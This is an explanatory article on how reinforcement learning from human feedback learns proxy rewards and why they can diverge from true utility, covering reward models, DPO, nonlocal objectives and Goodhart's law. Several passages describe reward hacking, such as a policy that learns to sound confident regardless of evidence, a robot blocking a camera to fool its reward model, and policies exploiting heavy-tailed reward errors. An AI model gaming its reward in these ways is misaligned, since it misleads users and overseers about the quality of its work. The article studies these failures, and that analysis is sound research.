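# Learned Proxy Rewards and True Utility in Open-Ended Tasks

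## How a reward is learned from judgements

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system using scores from a second system that has learned from people's judgements. Developers use it where they can recognise good work but cannot write a formula for it. The method became widely known through ChatGPT and remains a standard stage in training language models.

True utility is how good an output or course of action is, all things considered, for the people it is meant to serve. Developers cannot train on true utility directly, so they train on a substitute called the proxy reward. The system being trained is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible answer. The main question in what follows is how closely the proxy reward tracks true utility once a policy has been trained hard to raise it.

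### Why there is no direct measure

Some tasks can be checked automatically, such as a program with tests or a sum with an answer key. An open-ended task has many acceptable results and no complete automatic check of quality. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, gives the example of two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish. Unlike the question of who the president is, the question of which poem is better has no single correct answer, so a preference is about all one can collect.

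Summaries are the best-studied case. For years researchers scored them with ROUGE, a metric that counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) called ROUGE a rough proxy for quality and replaced it with a learned score. They first defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys a post to someone who will read only the summary. This definition doesn't settle how long a summary should be, since a longer one covers more but takes more time to read. To limit this problem, they kept only posts whose human-written summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long.

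Medical advice is harder to judge. When someone describes chest pain and asks what to do, a doctor can tell whether the reply is clear and fits accepted practice, but its worth also depends on what is causing the pain and what the patient then does. A research report can mislead even when a reader has checked every citation and found it correct, because the report may leave out a study that would overturn its conclusion.

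In all three cases, a competent reader can usually tell which of two attempts is better, often without being able to write either. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that the basic reason for collecting preferences is that judging is far easier than generating.

### From comparisons to a score

Stiennon and colleagues trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts, starting from a language model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. For each post they collected candidate summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the starting model and the original human summary. Hired labellers picked the better summary in each pair they were shown. Each of these choices is a preference label, and the published dataset contains 64,832 of them.

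The next step turns these labels into a reward model, a network that can give any output a score, including outputs no judge has seen. The usual recipe takes a language model and adds a small output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and an answer together. What remains is to connect the numbers to the labels, and for this nearly everyone uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

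P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and P is the probability that a judge prefers A. If A scores 3 and B scores 2, the difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the formula predicts that a judge will pick A about 73 times in 100. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' choices as probable as possible. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the judge's choice. In this example, it is about 0.31 if the judge picked A and about 1.31 if the judge picked B. An unexpected choice therefore moves the scores more than an expected one.

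Now let A score 103 and B score 102. The difference is still 1, so the prediction is still 0.73 and the penalty is the same. Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling* that adding the same constant to every score leaves both unchanged. Because judges compare answers to the same prompt, the constant can differ from one prompt to the next. The labels determine only differences in score, not where zero lies. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero by hand, shifting the scores so that the human reference summaries averaged 0. A reward model can thus rank two pieces of medical advice correctly without containing any information about whether the better one is safe to follow.

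The size of a difference in reward reflects only how reliably judges choose one answer over the other. If 95 judges in 100 prefer the version without a spelling mistake, the best-fitting difference is about 2.9, but if 55 in 100 prefer the version without a subtle and dangerous error, it is about 0.2. Some developers have asked labellers how strongly they prefer an answer and included the replies in the training formula. Lambert reports that Meta did this for its Llama 2 models but dropped the term for Llama 3 because the gains had diminished.

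### Optimising against the score

There are two main ways to use a reward model to get higher-scoring answers. The first is reinforcement learning, which changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores the whole answer, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update.

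They did not train on the raw score. From it they subtracted a penalty for moving away from the starting policy:

R = r(x, y) − β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started from, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point. For example, if β is 0.05 and training doubles the probability of every token in a 40-token summary, the logarithm is about 27.7 and the penalty is about 1.4, which more than cancels a gain of 1 in the score.

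Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and to keep its answers close to those the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's scores are most trustworthy. But the penalty discourages a move towards better work as much as an equally long move towards work that merely scores well.

The training worked by the measure the researchers chose. Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times its size that had only imitated human summaries. Part of the advantage came from the trained policies writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the larger 6.7-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the references about 65% of the time.

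The second way, best-of-n sampling, does not train the policy. The policy writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. With n = 1 the reward model has no influence, and a larger n selects more strongly for a high score. No KL penalty is needed, because every candidate comes from the unchanged policy. The extra computation happens at the time of use, when the policy must write n answers for each reply. Developers can avoid repeating this work by fine-tuning the policy on the winning answers, a procedure known as rejection sampling.

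Lambert's *Lecture 2* gives an example of rejection sampling with five prompts and four answers to each. Taking the top answer for each prompt keeps all five prompts in the training set. Taking the five highest scores overall selects two answers to one prompt and none to another, which Lambert warns can tilt the data towards easy prompts. Ranking scores across prompts is also risky because, under the Bradley-Terry formula, comparisons within a prompt don't set a common zero across prompts, so a 0.9 on one prompt and a 0.6 on another are not strictly comparable.

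### Doing without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, dates from 2023 and skips the reward model as a separate object. It rests on a piece of algebra. For a given reward and a given β, one can write down the policy that maximises the average of R: take the starting policy, multiply the probability of each answer by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Running the same equation backwards recovers a reward from any policy:

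r(x, y) = β · log[ π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ] + a constant that depends only on the prompt

The constant would be very hard to compute, but it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, which uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Developers can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the formula and train directly on the preference labels. If β = 0.1, and training has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the implied difference in reward is about 0.14, and the predicted probability that the judge prefers the chosen answer is about 0.53. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, class DPO as a source of implicit reward models, since the policy itself encodes the proxy reward. In its basic form, DPO learns only from a fixed set of comparisons, so the new answers that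 the policy learns to write during training are never scored.

### Finer-grained scores, and what is in use in 2026

The reward models described so far give one score to a whole answer. A process reward model instead scores each step of a piece of work, such as each line of a mathematical solution. The score represents either whether the step is correct or how likely it is to lead to a correct result, depending on how the model's makers label the steps.

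A rubric is a weighted list of criteria for an answer, and a verifier is the model that judges whether the answer meets each one. Combining the verdicts gives a single reward. The individual verdicts make it easier to see why an answer scored as it did, but an answer earns nothing for meeting a criterion that isn't on the list.

Developers in 2026 use several kinds of reward side by side. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sort them into models learned from preference labels, rules that check an answer automatically, and language models that act as judges (*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*). Automatic checks are used for mathematics and code, where they have driven much of the recent growth in reinforcement learning. Preference training is now one of several stages. Lambert's *RLHF Book* places it between instruction tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and reinforcement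 learning on checkable tasks. Language-model judges are easier to set up than trained reward models and are widely used in training, although Lambert notes that they tend to do worse on tests of reward-model accuracy. The dominant optimisation methods are still PPO and its relative GRPO, which compares each answer with others to the same prompt.

This account is based on published research and openly released models. Commercial laboratories disclose little about their preference data, so the exact mix of data behind the leading products is uncertain. Published research is still weakest on open-ended tasks. Yang and colleagues find that nearly all the reward functions they survey are for tasks that either have a checkable answer or reduce to pairwise preference.

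### Three gaps between the policy and what people want

When a policy trained this way disappoints, people often say that "the reward was wrong". That can mean three different things, with different remedies.

The earlier example of the patient with chest pain illustrates three kinds of error. The judge departs from true utility when, comparing two replies, they prefer the calm, reassuring one although the patient needed to go to hospital. The reward model departs from the judge when the judge would have picked a short reply urging the patient to call an ambulance, but the reward model scores a rambling one higher because it generally favours long answers. The policy departs from the reward model when the reward model correctly ranks the urgent reply first but the policy rarely writes it, because training stopped early or the KL penalty kept the policy close to its original behaviour.

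The gap between judge and true utility is the hardest to measure. Stiennon and colleagues saw a version of it in an earlier project, where labellers approved of summaries that the researchers thought fairly poor. They responded with detailed instructions, regular feedback and a shared chat room. Labellers then agreed with researchers on 77% (± 2 points) of comparisons, while researchers agreed with one another on 73% (± 4 points). This is good evidence that the labellers had learned the researchers' standard, but it cannot reveal an error that both groups share.

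Researchers usually measure the gap between a reward model and its judges by the model's accuracy on labels held back from training. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) puts the best results in practice at 60 to 75%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the shortfall comes from disagreement among the judges. If careful researchers disagree on about one summary pair in four, no single score can match every label, and accuracy alone does not separate the model's mistakes from the judges' disagreements.

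Lambert and Calandra wrote mainly about the loose fit between these stages, which they called objective mismatch. They took the term from an older branch of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to predict how its surroundings will respond and then plans with those predictions. A more accurate predictor can produce a worse controller, because its training doesn't measure success at the task. In RLHF, similarly, developers fit the reward model to agree with labels and the policy to raise the score, then assume that a rising score means a better system. Lambert and Calandra traced familiar faults of 2023 chatbots to that assumption, including wordiness, hedging and a Llama 2 model's refusal to explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer. In their account, the reward model overvalued phrases that didn't help the user, and the optimiser exploited the error.

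Lambert and Calandra's paper is a position paper and does not itself measure how far the stages drift apart. The benchmark scores, the third element of their scheme, are also proxies, so objective mismatch describes the second and third gaps much better than the first. Later work supports them on the second gap. Liu and colleagues, surveying reward models for reasoning tasks, conclude that accuracy on labelled pairs may not predict how well a reward model performs when it selects among many answers or trains a policy. DPO ties the reward and the policy together, which removes one source of mismatch, but Lambert and Calandra note that it inherits the same problems of choosing preference data and evaluating the result.

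The gaps also interact. Held-out accuracy measures how well the reward model predicts the judges on answers like those they compared. As optimisation closes the gap between policy and reward model, the policy starts to produce other kinds of answers, on which the gap between reward model and judge can widen. This is one way Goodhart's law arises, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. Fresh comparisons on the policy's new answers help, and Stiennon and colleagues designed their procedure to be repeated for that purpose. More labels from the same judges under the same conditions do not narrow the first gap, because even a reward model that predicted those judges perfectly would still give the higher score to the reassuring reply to the patient with chest pain.

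## What makes an objective nonlocal

An objective is nonlocal if its value depends on something outside what the judge looks at. For example, the judges who preferred the reassuring reply to the patient with chest pain saw only the reply, which did not include the cause of the pain. Some nonlocal objectives are still easy to learn from judgements and others are impossible to learn, so the term needs an exact definition.

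We write true utility as U(h, z). The history h is everything that happens, from the first action to the last consequence. The latent state z is the set of facts that affect the outcome but that the judge cannot observe. The judge observes a view v, such as one answer, one step of a solution, or the state of a project at one moment.

An objective is local to a view if U is a function of that view alone, so any two cases that look the same to the judge have the same utility. Whether a sentence contains a spelling mistake is local to the sentence. Locality depends on the view, so whether a document contradicts itself is nonlocal to a paragraph but local to the whole document.

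Nonlocality does no harm by itself. A doctor choosing between two drugs cannot see the genes that decide how a patient will respond, but if one drug helps 70% of similar patients and the other 50%, the doctor should pick the first. An objective is recoverable from a view if choosing by the judge's expected utility picks the same policy as choosing by true utility. To see when this holds, split the average utility of a policy π by what the judge sees:

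E_π[U] = Σ_v P_π(v) · E_π[U | v]

The judge replaces the last factor with a single number m(v), their own expectation of U given the view. This is safe if m(v) is correct for every policy on offer. It can fail if the judge is wrong about the unseen facts that usually accompany a view, or if two policies produce the same views but differ in those facts. For example, two systems may both write polished reports with accurate citations, but only one of them looks for contrary studies.

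### Four sources in one report

Suppose a health official must decide whether to fund a national screening programme for a cancer and asks an AI system for a report. A rater spends an hour on the report and scores it. The score can fail to reflect the report's worth for four separate reasons.

One source of nonlocality is facts that the output doesn't reveal. For example, a report might rely on a large trial and cite it correctly, but the trial's investigators left out patients who did badly. A report based on a sound trial would look the same on the page and be worth far more.

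An objective can also be nonlocal because it depends on later consequences. The official funds the programme or doesn't, clinics carry it out well or badly, and death rates change ten years later. The outcome also depends on how the official reads the report, since a vital caveat on page 30 helps little if the official stops at page 5. Regret-based preferences, which compare a decision with the best one available at the time, are one attempt to make the label reflect such consequences.

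The parts of the report can also interact. The chapter on costs assumes screening from age 50, and the chapter on benefits assumes screening from age 40. Either assumption is defensible, so a rater who grades each chapter separately gives both high marks. But the recommendation divides the benefits of one programme by the costs of the other, and the resulting ratio applies to neither programme.

Finally, value can belong to a set of outputs. The ministry asks for five reports because it wants five independent opinions, and the system writes its highest-scoring report five times in slightly different words. Each copy earns the full score, although the last four add almost nothing.

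These sources call for different remedies. A reader can catch the mismatched ages by reading the whole report, and the copies by reading all five reports together. Reading can't reveal the missing patients, but someone with access to the trial's records could find them today. Nobody can look up the death rates yet, because they depend partly on what people do in the future.

### Two modules that must match

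The simplest case in which judgements contain no information about the objective arises when parts interact. Suppose two modules of a program exchange dates, and each can write them in convention 0 (day first) or convention 1 (month first). The program works, and is worth 1, only if both modules use the same convention.

| | Second module uses 0 | Second module uses 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First module uses 0 | 1 | 0 |
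| First module uses 1 | 0 | 1 |

A judge sees one module at a time and compares a version that uses 0 with a version that uses 1. If the other module uses each convention half the time, each version is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. The judge has no reason to prefer either, so the labels split evenly and the Bradley-Terry formula gives both versions the same score. More labels would only make the estimate of this zero difference more precise. Two modules written separately using these scores match half the time.

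Now let the judge see both modules, but suppose the developers still score each module alone and add the two scores. Call the total S. Whatever the individual scores are,

S(0,0) + S(1,1) = S(0,1) + S(1,0)

because each side adds up the same four numbers. The two working programs therefore cannot both outscore the two broken ones. A reward model that scores the program as a whole has no such restriction. A judge who sees the whole program solves the problem at once, since a few comparisons between working and broken versions fill in the table.

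The separate labels fail here because the odds are even. If 80% of existing modules use convention 0 and every judge knows it, then 0 is worth 0.8 and 1 is worth 0.2. The labels favour 0 for both modules, and the program works. The objective is still nonlocal, but the shared custom makes it recoverable from separate labels. If instead the first module's judge expects the second module to use 0, and the second module's judge expects the first to use 1, the labels favour 0 for the first module and 1 for the second. The program then fails every time, which is worse than guessing, even though both judges reported their expectations honestly. Software teams prevent this by writing down the interface, so each judge knows which convention the other module uses.

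Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a similar case in which a rat in a maze has one best route to a large cheese and a small blue one, and another to the same large cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two routes may send the rat straight to the large cheese, missing both small ones. To collect all three, the rat has to combine the goals first and then plan. Developers who train a system on separately judged parts are combining behaviours, and nothing guarantees that the combination is good for the whole.

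### The argument, premise by premise

The two modules suggest a general argument that preference learning cannot recover some nonlocal objectives. The argument is about identifiability, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would uniquely determine the true objective. It has four premises, each of which can be tested against evidence.

1. True utility depends on something outside the judge's view. To refute this for a particular task, researchers could give a second group of judges a much wider view and find that their verdicts on the same outputs don't change.

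2. The labels depend only on the view and on what the judge already believed. A judge who runs the code or telephones the trial's investigators breaks this premise. The test is to keep the visible output fixed, change the hidden fact, and see whether the labels change too.

3. The judge's expectations do not make up for what is missing, so the objective is not recoverable. Evidence against this would be a set of policies that judges rank in the same order as their measured results. The set would have to include policies trained on those judges' labels, because training can change what lies behind a view.

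4. Nothing else in training supplies the missing information. A reward model usually starts as a language model that has read a great deal, and it may have learned that a cited trial was fraudulent or that most code in a given language writes the day first. A reward model that predicted real outcomes better than the judges who labelled its data would count against this premise.

The conclusion follows from the premises by comparing two possible objectives, one requiring the modules to match and the other requiring them to differ. A judge who sees one module and gives even odds on the other is indifferent under both objectives, so any set of labels is equally probable under either. No learning method can therefore identify the true objective from these labels, and the best programs under one objective are the worst under the other. Theorems on hidden state extend this reasoning to judges who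 see only part of what a system does.

The argument is stronger for some tasks than for others. In open-ended work, something of value almost certainly lies outside the view, and the premise about labels is close to a definition of the view. The disagreement is over the other two premises. People who think preference learning works well enough will say that experienced judges have good expectations about what they can't see, and that a pretrained network fills in much of what those expectations miss. Both replies may hold for familiar kinds of work with stable customs, but they may not hold for a policy that has learned to produce familiar-looking work by unfamiliar means. The argument also assumes that the view is fixed. In the module example, widening the view to whole programs lets preference labels recover the objective easily.

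### Values as functions of latent variables

Some people hold that the most important objectives stay nonlocal however much the judge sees. The best-known statement of this view is *The Pointers Problem*, by the alignment researcher Wentworth (2020). He models a person as an ideal decision-maker who maximises expected utility within a causal model of the world. Most variables in that model are things the person infers, such as trees, cars and other people's feelings, rather than raw sense data. The person's utility is a function of these inferred variables. For example, people want others to be happy, and someone who is smiling may be miserable.

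People also care about the real values of these variables, not just their own estimates of them. Wentworth gives the example of paying someone to engrave your name on a plaque that will leave the solar system on a spacecraft. You would mind if the engraver left your name off, even though you might never find out. A person can also value the happiness of people they will never meet or think about. People don't have to compute their total utility to act on such values, because they can choose between two actions by working out only what the actions change.

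An AI system that tries to learn such values from human judgements can learn the wrong ones. In Wentworth's example, the system shows a person pictures from several possible worlds and asks the person to rank the worlds. One world contains a genocide in a remote country, but few of the pictures show any sign of it, so the person ranks that world as high as the others. If a picture does include a news report of mass graves, the person ranks the world low, and the system may conclude that people prefer genocides to go unreported.

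Wentworth argues that having the person rank the system's possible actions instead of pictures would work only if the person could trace all of an action's effects and had accurate beliefs about the world. The action must also fit the person's concepts, and a premodern thinker might have had none that fit genetic engineering. A harder problem, he adds, is that some inferred variables correspond to nothing in the world. If someone values the happiness of ghosts and there are no ghosts, it is unclear what satisfying that value would mean.

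A later reviewer of Wentworth's post thought the main thing it left out was that people learn. The reviewer proposed that a person starts with a rough core model of the world and assigns utility to the states of that model. Every more detailed theory the person might come to believe includes a rule for translating its states back into the core ones. A physicist who learns about quantum fields can still tell which arrangements of those fields count as a happy friend. This explains how someone can keep their values while changing their beliefs. However, the core model itself cannot change, and the proposal does not tell an outsider how to find it.

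A comment beneath the post used a short piece of algebra to show how little a person's behaviour reveals about such values. For each record of observations o and actions a, average the person's utility over everything they can't see, using their own beliefs:

u′(o, a) = E[ u | o, a ]

This new utility function depends only on observations and actions. An agent that maximises u′ makes the same choices as one that maximises u, because the average of an average is the overall average. The commenter concluded that behaviour alone cannot show whether a person cares about hidden things or only about observations and actions. This supports Wentworth's earlier argument that behaviour underdetermines values even for a perfectly rational agent.

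The same algebra also supports an objection to Wentworth. If u and u′ always lead to the same choices, it seems that a system could learn u′ and ignore the latent variables. The reply is that u′ contains the person's beliefs as well as their values, so it changes when the beliefs or the policy change. How well this reply works depends on what changes. It doesn't work for ordinary learning, because o stands for the whole record of observations and u′ already includes whatever the person would conclude from each new observation.

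The reply matters when a better-informed agent takes over the choice. Suppose a patient believes that a medicine gives an 80% chance of recovery and that waiting gives 50%. An AI assistant has read a recall notice and knows that this batch is contaminated, which cuts the medicine's chance to 10%. The patient's u′ is 0.8 for the medicine and 0.5 for waiting, so an assistant that maximises u′ hands over the medicine. An assistant that combines its own knowledge with u, the plain wish to recover, advises waiting. The recall notice is not among the patient's observations, so u′ does not reflect it.

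The reply also works when the judge cannot see everything the policy does. Suppose that before training, 90% of confident-sounding reports reach the right conclusion and 70% of hedged ones do. The substitute utility is then 0.9 for a confident report and 0.7 for a hedged one. A policy trained on those values learns to sound confident whatever the evidence, and the share of confident reports that are right falls to 50%. The substitute utility is still higher for confident reports, although correct values would now be higher for hedged ones. This mismatch cannot arise in the commenter's original set-up, where the same agent does both the averaging and the acting and knows its own actions.

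So u′ reproduces the behaviour of the agent whose beliefs went into it, but it is not a safe target for training another agent.

### What a step-by-step reward can express

Even a system that knew the objective exactly might be unable to express it in the form that standard reinforcement learning requires, a Markov decision process. In this process, an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward at each step. The sequence of states and actions is the trajectory, and the total reward over it, usually with later rewards discounted, is the return. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step, not on how the agent got there. Many researchers have accepted the "reward hypothesis", which holds that every goal can be described as maximising the expected sum of such rewards.

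Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that this is false for some tasks. They defined a task in three ways. The simplest is a set of acceptable policies, each of which fixes one action for every state. A reward captures such a task if all the acceptable policies have the highest expected return from the starting state and all other policies have a lower one. Under each of the three definitions, there are tasks that no Markov reward captures.

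In one of their examples, a walker on a grid must always move in the same direction, which can be any of the four. The state is the walker's position. No reward works for this task, which is easiest to see if the walk may begin in any cell. If always going right and always going up are both optimal, then right and up are both optimal moves in every cell. A walker who alternates between the two therefore makes only optimal moves and earns the full return despite failing the task.

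Another example has the same structure as the two modules. There are two states and two actions, and the agent must choose a different action in each state. If its choices affect only the rewards, the returns of the four policies satisfy the same equation as the module scores, so any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal.

To find out how common such tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, using small environments that typically had four states and three actions. They then used linear programming to check whether any reward would capture each set. In nearly all the settings, some of the tasks had no suitable reward, and the share with one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments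 but no single reward that works in all of them.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives the exact conditions a goal must meet for a Markov reward to exist. A goal here is a preference between probability distributions over histories. The preference must satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern utility axioms and a fifth, called temporal γ-indifference. Under the fifth axiom, adding the same step to the front of two possible continuations may weaken the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, but may not reverse it.

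The module task breaks this axiom because the first step can reverse the preference about the second. A second module that uses 0 is better if the first module used 0 and worse if the first used 1. Bowling and colleagues explained Abel's two-state example in the same way. They found another of Abel's examples less convincing, in which the acceptable and unacceptable policies differ only in a state the agent never reaches. They argued that there is no reason for a goal to distinguish those policies, since they produce identical histories.

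The four older axioms also exclude some goals, because they require every pair of options to be ranked, even if only as equally good. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward cannot encode a goal whose parts are incomparable or have no common measure. For example, a person may have no settled view on how to trade justice against mercy. This is different from valuing them equally, but a scalar reward cannot represent that difference.

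A strong practical objection to all these results is that developers usually need only one good policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, note that any policy that fixes one action in each state is optimal under some Markov reward. In the module example, a reward of 1 for every use of convention 0 makes the program with two 0s the best. Skalse and Abate reply that in complex tasks training seldom finds the optimum, so the reward must also rank the imperfect policies that training does find. The module example supports their reply, because the same reward gives each of the two broken programs a score of 1 and the working program with two 1s a score of 0. Someone must also have chosen the convention already, and judges who saw one module at a time could not have told the developers which to choose.

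Skalse and Abate find that when a task is a full ranking of policies, scalar Markov rewards can express almost none of the tasks in three useful classes. The first is balancing several goals, which a scalar reward can express only if the overall goal is a weighted sum of the separate ones. This excludes ranking policies by their worst result on any goal, as when a reader judges a report by its weakest chapter. The second is caution about risk, such as preferring a guaranteed return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. The third is modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done. One example is "You should always be able to return to the start state", which an agent can satisfy without ever going back.

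The standard way to handle a reward that depends on the past is to add memory to the state. If the state includes the first module's convention when the agent writes the second, an ordinary reward of 1 for a match captures the task. Bowling and colleagues give a general method that assumes only the four older axioms. The reward for a step is the change in utility it brings, u(history with the step) − u(history without it), and these rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. However, the agent or its designer may have to remember everything. *Rewarding Behaviors* gives an early algorithm for reducing that burden. Users write the conditions for reward in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events, and the algorithm works out what to add to the state.

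Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, show the benefits and limits of memory. An agent has two goals, and its utility is the smaller of its two totals. It first receives 4 points on one goal, picked at random, and then chooses which goal receives another 4. An agent that remembers the first reward chooses the other goal and always ends with a utility of 4, while an agent without memory guesses right half the time and averages 2.

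The remembering agent still needs to observe its rewards after training, which may be impossible if they came from laboratory sensors. Vamplew and Foale suggest using a learned reward model instead, but warn that it would always report the average of the chance event, 2 points on each goal. The remembered reward would then carry no information about what happened, and the agent's utility would fall back to 2. If a safe alternative always gave 3 points on each goal, this agent should take it, although an agent that saw its true rewards should not. The designers therefore have to train the agent with the reward model from the start, so that it learns what it can achieve without the missing information.

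Memory can restore only what someone has observed. Bowling and colleagues allow for a designer who observes more than the agent and uses those observations to calculate the reward, but the designer's preferences are still defined over the designer's own observations. The theorem therefore doesn't cover anything that neither of them observes, such as the patients missing from the trial.

Part of the repair is already in place for language models, because the state in which a model writes each word includes all the text so far. A reward model that reads the complete answer can also judge how its parts fit together. The restriction returns when a scorer reads one step without the earlier ones, or when the value depends on separate pieces of work taken together. If an assistant advises the health official in ten conversations and a reward model scores each conversation alone, the total reward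 is the sum of ten separate scores, and it gives the assistant no reason to keep its advice in the tenth conversation consistent with its advice in the first.

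## When optimising a proxy lowers true utility

A policy can improve even when its proxy reward misses part of true utility, because it gets better at the part the proxy captures. Further training may eventually make the policy worse, depending on the kind of error in the proxy and what the policy must give up to raise its score.

### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimising a measure can break its relation to the goal.

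Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for error in the score. Judges disagree, so a reward model's scores contain some noise, and the winner of a best-of-n selection is usually a good answer whose score was also raised by noise.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selecting for a high score leads to cases where the score and the goal are no longer correlated. A reward model trained on short summaries, like Stiennon and colleagues', may learn that more detail is better, which can be true of a 30-word summary but not a 500-word one. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two causes: the learned relation may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a short stretch of a curve, or the true relation may change, as when the wind exceeds a gauge's design limit. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of open problems in the theory of rational agents, describes this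 form as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart because behaviour changes sharply.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the score and the goal are correlated but raising the score does not advance the goal. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to reward length. A policy can then raise its score by writing longer answers that contain no more information.

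Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent exploits the measure for its own ends. Manheim and Garrabrant mention a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead moved between the object and the camera, which tricked the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak to manipulate a score deliberately, and warned that their measurements might not apply to systems that can.

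### Why independent noise alone does no harm

Manheim and Garrabrant model the regressional form as a goal plus normal noise. Let the proxy reward be M = X + Z, where X is true utility and Z is an error independent of X. Suppose that both are normally distributed with mean zero, and define

k = Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

To find the expected true utility at a given score, consider the quantity X − kM. Its covariance with M is Var(X) − k(Var(X) + Var(Z)), which is zero. Two jointly normal quantities with zero covariance are independent, so X − kM averages zero whatever the value of M. Therefore

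E[X | M = m] = k · m

Each extra point of proxy reward brings k points of true utility on average, and the other 1 − k points are error.

For example, suppose true utility has a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 3. Then k is 0.25, and error accounts for three quarters of the variance in scores. The table shows the expected results of best-of-n sampling.

| Answers written | Proxy reward of the winner | True utility of the winner | Error |
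|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.77 | 2.31 |
| 100 | 5.02 | 1.25 | 3.76 |
| 1,000 | 6.48 | 1.62 | 4.86 |

Proxy reward increasingly overstates true utility, but expected true utility still rises, because k is positive whenever the answers differ in true utility. Expected true utility cannot fall even if true utility is not normally distributed, provided the noise is independent and normal. Its slope at a score m is then Var(X | M = m) / Var(Z), which is never negative.

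*Embedded Agency* calls regressional Goodhart the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule gives a corrected estimate k · m, where m is the proxy score and k is smaller for noisier scores. Manheim and Garrabrant say that it cannot be avoided. Both are right, because multiplying every score by the same k corrects the estimates of true utility but leaves the same answer ranked first. The correction can change the choice only if some scores are noisier than others. For example, a score of 3 with k = 0.5 is corrected to 1.5, which is less than the 1.8 given by a score of 2 with k = 0.9.

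### Errors with heavy tails

Optimising a proxy can lower true utility if very large errors are fairly common. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the effect of over-optimising a measure depends on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the measure and the goal. It distinguishes a weak Goodhart's law, under which over-optimising is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful.

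Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty may not protect true utility when reward errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly, as t grows, than any exponential e^(−at). Financial returns are an example.

Their proof depends on how little KL divergence a policy needs to make rare high scores more common. Suppose that under the starting policy the chance of a score above t is 1/t³ for any t above 1, so the average score is 1.5. A new policy leaves nearly all its answers unchanged but raises the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a hundred. Scores in that range average 1,500, so the overall average rises by about 15, at a KL divergence of about 0.15. If the policy instead raises the chance of a score above 1,000,000 from one in 10¹⁸ to one in 100,000,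 the average rises by the same amount, but the KL divergence is only 0.0003. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of 0.0003 could raise the average by only about 0.02.

No matter how strong the penalty is, some policy therefore earns an enormous proxy reward and loses almost nothing to the penalty. If true utility is light-tailed, its average under this policy stays close to its average under the starting policy, because nearly all the answers are the same. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", although they prove only that the gain in true utility disappears, which is El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak law. Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern when they dropped the penalty and kept every answer whose proxy reward was above a threshold. If the errors are independent and heavy-tailed, raising the threshold eventually brings expected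 true utility back to its starting average.

These theorems show that such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that under a fixed penalty both the reward and the KL divergence would grow, which might leave room for real improvement. They are more worried about developers who hold the KL divergence at a target value. Within that limit, a policy can shift towards better answers or towards rare answers with huge reward errors. Once the errors are large enough, the policy gets more reward from the rare answers than from improving quality.

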